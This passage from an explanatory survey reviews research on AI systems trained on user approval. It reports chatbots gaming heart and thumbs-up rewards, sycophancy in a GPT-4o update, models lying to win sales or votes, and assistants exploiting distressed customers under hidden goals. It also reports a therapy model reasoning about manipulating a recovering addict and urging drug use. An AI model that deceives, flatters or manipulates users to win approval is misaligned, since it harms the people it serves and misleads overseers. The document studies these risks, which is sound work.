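Meta has since trained a model on reactions from real users, and the result was much milder. In the Meta AI app, people can put a heart on a response. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as part of the reward for a chatbot, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on users, with at least a million prompts each:

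| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot that Han and colleagues had trained hardest to earn hearts began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, sometimes several times in a row. This is a fairly harmless form of gaming. The heart-predicting model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. The safety score was meant to counteract this.

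Users leave hearts on about one in every thousand responses, so the 28% rise added fewer than three hearts per ten thousand responses. A developer who trains a model on such a rare signal relies mostly on feedback from the few users who give it.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that severe risks of disempowerment were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying that the words weren't really theirs.

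These ratings don't show that training caused the behaviour. Some people may want to hand over a decision and be satisfied with the result. But the ratings do suggest that a thumbs-up can reward responses that users would reject on reflection. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes similar evidence from experiments, in which people rated sycophantic responses as higher quality and were more willing to use them again, even though those responses made their views more extreme and more certain.

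### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered this problem in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable responses. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the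 ratings.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because of the positive results from users, and later called that the wrong decision. Those results were a poor check on a model trained partly on users' ratings, since a model that had learned to please people would probably do well in both the ratings and the trial.

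OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a release, and to give more weight to testers' judgement even when user tests look good. It considers ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and didn't promise to stop using them.

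Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement during training, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops a model from endorsing users' false beliefs more often than it did before training. This targets the cause more directly than a test before release, but developers have to know which behaviour to penalise. A penalty on agreeing with false beliefs wouldn't, for example, stop a booking assistant from discouraging a trip.

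### Training models to win sales and votes

Purchases and votes are also forms of approval, and companies and campaigns have strong reasons to seek more of them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then reinforced the more popular message. In one version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

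Their headline figures are a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales and election figures each combine results from different training runs, and the increases in harmful content are relative to rates that were often low. Results from single runs, all with text feedback, are easier to interpret:

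| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

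The rise in misrepresentation is small enough to be noise. El and Zou measured the rate three times before training, and the results ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider gap than the rise in the table. Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is much clearer, but Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. With a second simulated audience, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, while election disinformation didn't change.

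In these experiments, training for approval often made messages less honest even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful, but the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the model and the audience. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention that material. Real people chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou suggest that real customers might punish invented facts more than simulated customers would, because they can draw on outside knowledge.

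### Intended and selected manipulation

Sometimes an assistant manipulates people because somebody gave it a goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) put hidden sales goals in the instructions of 15 models acting as customer service assistants. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

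Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies. The purpose is easy to locate here because it is written in the instructions.

Meta's chatbot said goodbye too often because users had responded to goodbyes with hearts, and training made goodbyes more common. It had no instruction to do this. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training likewise raises the probability of whatever scores well, whether or not the model represents the user's weakness or plans to exploit it.

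The therapy model is harder to classify. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before answering, it sometimes described a plan to manipulate. For a gullible user trying to stay off methamphetamine, it wrote that it should validate his beliefs so that he would keep coming back, and then encouraged him to take the drug. When the researchers changed only his character traits, it suggested other ways to cope. This looks intentional, but the instructions had pushed the model hard to state its motives, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces a model's answer. The model also nearly always wrote that it was acting for the user's good. Williams and colleagues think training may have taught it to justify whatever had earned approval.

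If Ana says yes without the facts she needs, her consent is uninformed, whether or not the assistant intended to mislead her. Intention matters more for deciding who is responsible and what to fix. An investigator can look for a hidden goal in an operator's instructions, but if training selected for the behaviour, there may be no instruction to find. Developers would then have to compare the model before and after training and check which responses the reward favoured.

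The conversation alone may not reveal which kind of case it is. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to tell whether a sales push came from a hidden goal. When the assistant had instructions to conceal its goal, the detectors scored 53% on a measure where guessing gets 50%. Training them on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures attempts and effects separately in experiments on public policy, finance and health. This helps because a model can try to manipulate people and fail, and a behaviour that training selected can change their answers without any attempt to manipulate them.

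## An assistant that can change the user's preferences

If a chatbot talks a customer into buying the wrong television, she can regret the purchase, and designers can penalise the chatbot for that regret. But if an assistant changes what a person wants, he may have no regret. He may sincerely approve of what it did, even though he would have refused beforehand. Both answers are his own, so the question is whether the assistant needs consent from the person he was before the change or the person he is after it.

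*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. In a second version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her worries, and she goes back to fast food and ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

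### A model in which preferences change

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward. The ordinary version has one fixed reward function. Theirs has a whole family of them, and five parts in all:

- S is the set of possible states of the world, with s_t the state at step t.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. Her cognitive state θ_t includes anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's acts at step t, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
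- A is the set of acts open to the AI, with a_t the act at step t.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the AI's act.
- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step.

T depends on the AI's action, so the action can affect both what the person will want next and what happens in the world. R_θ can also score steps that occur when the person is in a cognitive state other than θ. For example, Alice can say today what she thinks of eating fast food next month, regardless of what she will think of it then. To score a period of H steps, designers add up R_θ over those steps, and they must choose which θ to use at each one.

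According to Carroll and colleagues, an AI influences someone's preferences if its actions change the probabilities of the cognitive states she will pass through from what they would be if it did nothing.

### Converting Bob

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories at each step or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two Bobs score these acts very differently:

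| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before conversion | −100 | +10 |
| Bob after conversion | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises Bob's approval at each moment, so that the Bob who exists at step t scores step t. The total is

Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The first showing costs 100, because the unconverted Bob scores it. Every later showing earns 100, because by then he has changed. Over H steps, the two obvious policies are worth

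always show: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

never show: 10H.

Showing wins when 90H is greater than 200, which means from three steps onwards.

| Steps | Never show | Always show | "Always show" as the unconverted Bob scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

A stronger aversion only means the system needs more steps before converting Bob is worthwhile. If the unconverted Bob scored the material at −1,000, the system would convert him whenever it had at least 13 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two cognitive states and a change that can't be reversed. If the person's average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, influencing them becomes optimal over a long enough period.

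Bob could protect himself by making his initial score more negative the longer the period lasts. But the converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and this back-and-forth would continue indefinitely.

A system that adds up scores from a person's different selves can even choose influence that all of them oppose. In another example, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After his preferences change, he scores them at 25 and 20. He prefers being left alone in both states, but the system keeps influencing him because that earns 20 points a step, more than the 5 for leaving him alone in his original state.

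Designers might limit the system to planning two steps ahead, which would protect Bob but make other cases worse. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust in the site later, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead may not. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. For example, a video site may choose each recommendation by predicting how long the viewer will stay that session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the site keeps retraining on the results, the system can end up choosing much as a long-term planner would.

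### The would-be poet

Letting the initial Bob score every step, by replacing θ_t in the sum with θ_0, makes the system leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues show why this fix isn't enough with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike it.

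An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences gets him to start writing and then keeps him writing, even though he now scores every step at −10. The rule would recommend the same thing if he scored each step at −10,000. It also seems meant to stop the assistant from changing Derek's preferences, but the assistant still changes them while satisfying the old ones.

The initial preferences may not be worth protecting anyway. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy material, and will convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

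An assistant can lock in a user's preferences without persuasion. In one version of the cooking game Overcooked, a person initially cares only about the score and delivering finished soups, but would start to enjoy handling onions if he tried it. A robot partner that serves his initial preferences has an incentive to block his way to the pot so that he never finds this out.

### Eight rules about whose approval counts

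Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Each amounts to a rule about which of a person's selves decides. The last two columns give the policy that follows from each rule for Bob, if he starts unconverted, and for Derek.

| Objective | Whose approval counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The current self, each for its own moment | Convert him, given three steps or more | Leave him alone |
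| Final reward | The last self, for the whole period | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step, then stop |
| Initial reward | The first self, for the whole period | Leave him alone | Encourage him throughout |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the AI | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current self, but the AI may not alter the course of his preferences | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
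| Myopic reward | The current self, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers choose, such as a better-informed one | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The final-reward rule gives the AI the most freedom, because the AI can change the user into someone who will approve of what it did. Under this rule, the AI would convert Bob even if there is only one step. In Derek's case, it would stop encouraging him at the end, presumably so that he is ambitious again when he looks back.

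Recommender systems that count clicks come close to the real-time reward rule, and chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished responses come close to the final reward rule. Shopping chatbots did better when customers rated them with hindsight, but those customers had gained information and presumably still wanted the same things from a television. Hindsight ratings are a much weaker check on a system that can change what people want.

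Only two rules leave both men alone without relying on the designers to pick the right self, and both do so by letting the AI do very little. An AI that is not allowed to alter the course of anyone's preferences would make a poor teacher or therapist. Carroll and colleagues also count leaving Derek alone as a success, which is debatable because it means he never pursues his greatest ambition.

### Consent before and after a change of mind

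All eight rules have the AI rely on forecasts of approval, and none requires it to get anyone's permission. If permission is what matters, it has to come before the act. Bob would refuse if the system asked him before first showing him a conspiracy theory. Once converted, he may be glad it was shown to him and may forgive the system, but his later approval can't serve as permission for something the system has already done.

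His approval is also poor evidence that the change was good for him, because a successful conversion would produce it either way.

Ordinary agreement can also change a user's preferences, though less strongly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences had been weak or uncertain. If Ana agrees to share her health records and is content with that a week later, she may be content partly because she said yes.

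People's later selves still have authority over what happens next. People can normally withdraw consent, so if Derek tires of poetry, he can tell the assistant to stop encouraging him. Alice's case is harder because she tried to give up this power in advance. If she has simply changed her mind about fast food, her present request seems to take priority, at least when the stakes are one meal. If the assistant eased her worries until they went away, it helped produce the request, so obeying her shows less respect for her.

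But a strict rule that the earlier self decides would also forbid some influence that most people welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will energise her. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the nudges even for times when she will be tired.

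Diana's case has the same numbers and mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the scores and the transitions between states can't distinguish the two cases. Any reason to treat them differently has to come from other facts, such as how the influence works or whether Diana hired the trainer.

### Unambiguous desirability

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow some influence without first deciding which influence is legitimate. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that a person in cognitive state θ expects from a policy π. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

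EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Every self the person could become must find the AI at least as good as no AI. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that no other passing policy can improve on for one self without making it worse for another.

This lets any single self veto an action. Replacing one quiet step with a conspiracy theory lowers the unconverted Bob's score by 110 points, so no policy that includes a conspiracy theory can pass. The tired Diana blocks the trainer in the same way. Doing nothing always passes because the test compares every policy with doing nothing. The converted Bob would score ten steps of inaction at −1,000, but he can't veto inaction.

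Unanimity can also permit influence that seems dubious. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Unanimity permits this, even though Charlie then scores his situation at −5 per step, down from −1, because he is more anxious and still missing his target.

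Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can restrict an AI to improvements that no version of the user would dispute, which often leaves it doing nothing, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. If almost nothing meets the first standard in some setting, the researchers suggest that this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system. Their examples are very simple and assume that the AI has exact information about people's preferences. They note that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because better information wouldn't settle which preferences should count. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

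The test also requires a clear definition of doing nothing. A news feed has to show something, and in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems inevitably influence their users' preferences, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to avoid it.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

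The researcher Nora Ammann argued in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that AI systems can go wrong by causing illegitimate changes in people's values or by preventing legitimate ones. The second danger includes locking people into their current values. Two people may both come to love jazz, one legitimately and the other not. Ammann holds that the difference lies in how the change happened, since there is nothing wrong with loving jazz.

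Ammann's series of essays, *The Value Change Problem*, proposes judging a change by the degree to which the person determined it herself. This criterion fits Bob's case fairly well if the system chose everything he saw. It is less helpful when a person binds her later self, for example by signing an agreement that she expects to resent. She determined the restriction herself, but her later self will want something else. Ammann accepts that self-determination alone doesn't settle every case.

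Kanwal and Tran would let an AI try to improve people's well-being, but only within limits on how it changes them. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. One limit, "inner coherence", caps the conflict between these layers, added up over time:

Σ γ^t D(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε,

where D measures how far the layers disagree about what to do, γ can give less weight to distant conflict and ε is the amount designers will tolerate. A second limit, "reflective endorsement", caps how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole course of events, as judged by her final self.

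Bob's conversion could pass both conditions. The converted Bob endorses it, and a thorough conversion might leave his wants, identity and values in better agreement than before. Kanwal and Tran also want changes to be epistemically grounded and bounded against manipulation, and an objection to Bob's conversion would have to rest mostly on those conditions. Their model helps by separating beliefs from preferences, which Carroll and colleagues combine. If Bob wants conspiracy theories because he now believes false things, designers can object to the false beliefs without deciding which of his preferences is better. Derek's dislike of being a poet doesn't rest on a factual mistake, so designers can't object to it in the same way.

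Another approach is to require permission in advance for the influence itself. Bob would refuse, though his refusal wouldn't prevent him from changing his mind without the system's help. Diana could agree when she signs up with the trainer, and Derek could ask for encouragement and later call it off. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express this directly, because a person in it scores the AI's acts but not the shift from one cognitive state to another. They suggest that letting people score such shifts may help capture legitimacy and autonomy.

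Asking permission in advance is also difficult. A feed could take Bob from ordinary news to conspiracy theories in fifty small steps. If the system asked him about one video at a time, he might agree to all fifty, even though he would have said no at the start to where they lead. A system that can forecast the whole sequence would therefore have to tell him where it ends as well as what comes next. Derek's consent raises a different problem, because he may not be able to understand in advance what it will be like to dislike the life he has always wanted.

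A change of mind is also hard to tell from noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that were repeated within and across sessions. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the comparison was harder.

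Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but it can't tell them apart from choices alone. They leave open whether the AI should follow the earlier answer, the later one, an average or none of these. An assistant could also exploit this variation by asking repeatedly, as websites can with cookie banners.

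### Measured persuasion by AI

Experiments have found that a short conversation can shift people's choices considerably. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to talk to one of three agents built on GPT-4o. The conversations were about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

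A neutral agent tried to help the person. A second agent had a hidden goal. It earned 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the good one. A third agent had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

| Result after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
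| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

In the paper's abstract, the rate of harmful purchases is 62.3% for the hidden-goal agent and 35.8% for the neutral one. The hidden goal raised harmful switches by about 30 percentage points in both areas. The effect size was 0.68 on Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, which researchers would usually call medium to large. Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference, but the agent without the list still knew the participant's personality traits and had instructions to consider the associated vulnerabilities.

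Most participants didn't seem to notice the manipulation. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% of those who talked to the simpler manipulative agent found it helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. But the problems and products were invented, so participants had little reason to defend their original choices.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes a far larger set of experiments by Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or read information cards that also favoured one side. The comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided information. Google DeepMind instructed one version of the model to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive anyone.

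The results varied by subject:

- On public policy, both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition.
- In finance, both versions changed more beliefs than the cards and got more people to stake a small bonus on their investment choice.
- In health, the version with instructions to manipulate reversed more people's preferences between two food supplements. The other version did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had.

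Using more manipulative tactics didn't reliably make the AI more influential. On public policy, 30.3% of responses from the version told to use these tactics contained them, compared with 8.8% from the other version, but the two versions were about equally persuasive. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of facts. So the fact that someone changed their mind after talking to an AI is not enough to show that the AI's influence was illegitimate.

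Warnings may remove much of the effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. Some used an interface that named the manipulative tactics as they appeared and explained what hidden incentive the tactics might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the AI's goal than those of people without the warnings. Outside an experiment, the warnings would depend on software that can detect the manipulation, and detection is difficult when an assistant has instructions to conceal its goal.

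Sabour and colleagues and the Google DeepMind researchers measured choices right after the conversation, so their results show that AI can change what people choose in the moment, but not that it gives them lasting new preferences like Bob's. Sabour and colleagues list long-term effects as a question for future work.

Some evidence about sustained use comes from social media. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment before the 2018 US elections in which researchers randomly chose people to stop using Facebook. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The design is close to Carroll and colleagues' baseline because it compares people who use a system with similar people for whom the system does nothing.

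## Acting on what people would want if they knew more

One rule that Carroll and colleagues compared lets designers decide which version of a person has the final say, and a natural choice is a wiser, better-informed version. An AI that defers to that version acts on idealized consent. The most ambitious proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) suggested as the starting goal for a superintelligent AI. He didn't want programmers to impose their morality on everyone else, but he also thought that simply granting people's wishes could be disastrous.

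### Fred's two boxes

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. We could help Fred and leave the choice to him by telling him where the diamond is or letting him look inside the boxes. We could also get him the diamond without leaving him the choice, by handing him box B or quietly moving the diamond into box A.

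CEV does the same for harder questions and for everyone alive. The AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want after four kinds of change:

1. They know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
2. They think faster or better. Someone with a complicated plan for reaching a banana might find a simple one after another week's thought.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI would predict what he would want with less hatred.
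4. They have grown up further together, so the prediction includes what they would learn from and argue about with each other.

Yudkowsky describes three ways the result may be unclear. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when they would turn down a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to them as they are now. At a short distance they would agree as soon as they heard the explanation, but at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

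"Coherent" refers to agreement between people. The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, are clear and predictable, and meet no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow. The AI shouldn't fill the world with cheesecake on that basis, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecake they have. Yudkowsky had doubts about these rules before he finished the essay, because they could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

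His later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explains the idea more simply. If nearly everyone would want the AI to prevent their destruction but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the destruction and not intervene in the choice of toppings.

The method for combining people's wishes matters a great deal. One suggestion is to have them bargain, with a randomly chosen person deciding everything if the bargaining fails. A 2023 note on the Arbital page credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in this. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, the expected value of failed bargaining is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing, so they would hand over the whole future to avoid it. Yudkowsky agrees,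 and adds that anyone who might miss this flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliable enough to build CEV.

### The off switch and the Last Judge

Yudkowsky thought the AI should never force an answer, so he considered requiring it to leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut itself down if people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic. He also considered a safeguard that would let programmers stop the process before it became irreversible but not steer it towards results they liked.

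They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky wasn't sure about this, because a good future might horrify a present-day judge. Many Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by America in 2000, including some of its moral improvements.

The programmers' definition of volition would be provisional, since the AI would use it to work out which definition people would prefer. This lets people correct mistakes, but only through a process that the first definition starts. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each implying that people would prefer it. He wasn't very worried about this as long as all of them led to a good world. The differences matter more if the result is meant to substitute for somebody's permission.

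Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult for a first superintelligent AI. It suggests starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks and treating CEV as something people could agree to attempt later.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more modest way to use idealized judgement. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible act if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the act with the highest expected rating.

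| | CEV | Approval-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement counts | Humanity's, where people's extrapolated wishes agree | One overseer's |
| How far the AI idealizes it | Perhaps by decades of imagined learning and growth | At first, by a few hours of ordinary thought |
| What it applies to | What the AI should bring about, or even what should replace it | What the AI should do next |

If Arthur, the agent, plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh, his overseer, would think are good after studying them, even if Arthur can see better ones. This limits what Arthur can achieve, but it also limits the damage from a mistake. If Hugh doesn't care and rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, and someone will probably notice. By contrast, an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem. Christiano hoped to improve the overseer and the agent gradually,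 with each overseer approving the next change.

Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur is 99% sure that a bridge is safe and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it is. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses despite a 1% chance of disaster. If Hugh instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.999, because it wastes only a few minutes, the detour's expected rating is 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.999, and Arthur takes it. Predicting only whether someone would say yes or no has the same weakness, because a 99% chance of a yes doesn't show how bad the action would be in the other 1% of cases.

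Arthur doesn't have to ask Hugh anything. He would ask if he predicted that Hugh would approve of being consulted, but otherwise he relies on a forecast of what an idealized Hugh would consent to. Critics also worried that Arthur might find an act whose description would brainwash the imagined Hugh into approving. Christiano proposed keeping the overseer smarter than the process that generates the options. He also wanted Arthur to take only internal steps that Hugh would approve of, which would rule out looking for errors in Hugh's ratings.

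Christiano was wary of longer reflection, because thinking for a very long time, or discovering that he was in a thought experiment, might change what he cared about. A few hours at a desk in normal conditions seemed much safer. Designers would still have to define "at length" and "normal", but they could compare the forecast with what a real Hugh says after an afternoon of reflection, which they couldn't do if the forecast assumed fifty years of imagined growth.

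### Full-information theories

Philosophers proposed ideal selves long before AI researchers did, mostly to explain what is good for a person. On a subjective theory of well-being, something is good for her because she wants it. But she may want to marry someone who would make her miserable, or not want pineapple because she has never tasted it. Many subjectivists therefore appeal to what she would want if fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought the better of two things is the one people prefer when they know both well.

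Giving people what their fully informed selves would want for themselves can go wrong, because those selves may have very different needs. If a labourer's informed self has studied mathematics for years, she may want to spend every evening proving theorems, which would be little use to a labourer who never studied it. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser and asking what that self would want the actual person to want.

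Michael Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, also treats the ideal self as an adviser. In 1994 he had argued that everyone's basic desires would converge if they reasoned well enough, but he now thinks this argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises and find satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. One ends up a utilitarian and the other doesn't. To decide which of them reasoned from credible premises, Smith would already need to know what is worth wanting, which their reasoning was supposed to show.

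CEV doesn't need complete convergence, since it leaves alone the questions on which people still disagree. But Smith's example is also a problem for predicting one person's ideal answer. If two careful thinkers can reach different conclusions, the same thinker might reach either one, depending on what she considers first.

### One person and many lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable, and Connie Rosati made a related argument the following year. To compare all the lives open to her, an ideal self would need to know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences rule out others. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has had many kisses can't experience another as her first, so no one could know what all her possible first kisses would be like.

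She could try to live every life in turn, but the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. Wiping her memory between them would prevent this, but then she couldn't compare them.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes that an AI could avoid the problem by modelling many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and having them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. No single version would have to know everything. One commenter objected that if a parliament doesn't settle how to weigh different people's interests, it's unclear why it would settle how to weigh those of different versions of one person.

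Another commenter suggested that the ideal self could use the person's present values to judge accurate descriptions of experiences, without having the experiences. Someone addicted to heroin may think heroin is wonderful, but the commenter didn't want an AI to give him heroin for that reason. This seems right for heroin, but present values are a poor guide to whether you would like pineapple if you have never tasted it. Somebody therefore has to decide which experiences should be allowed to change the ideal self's mind.

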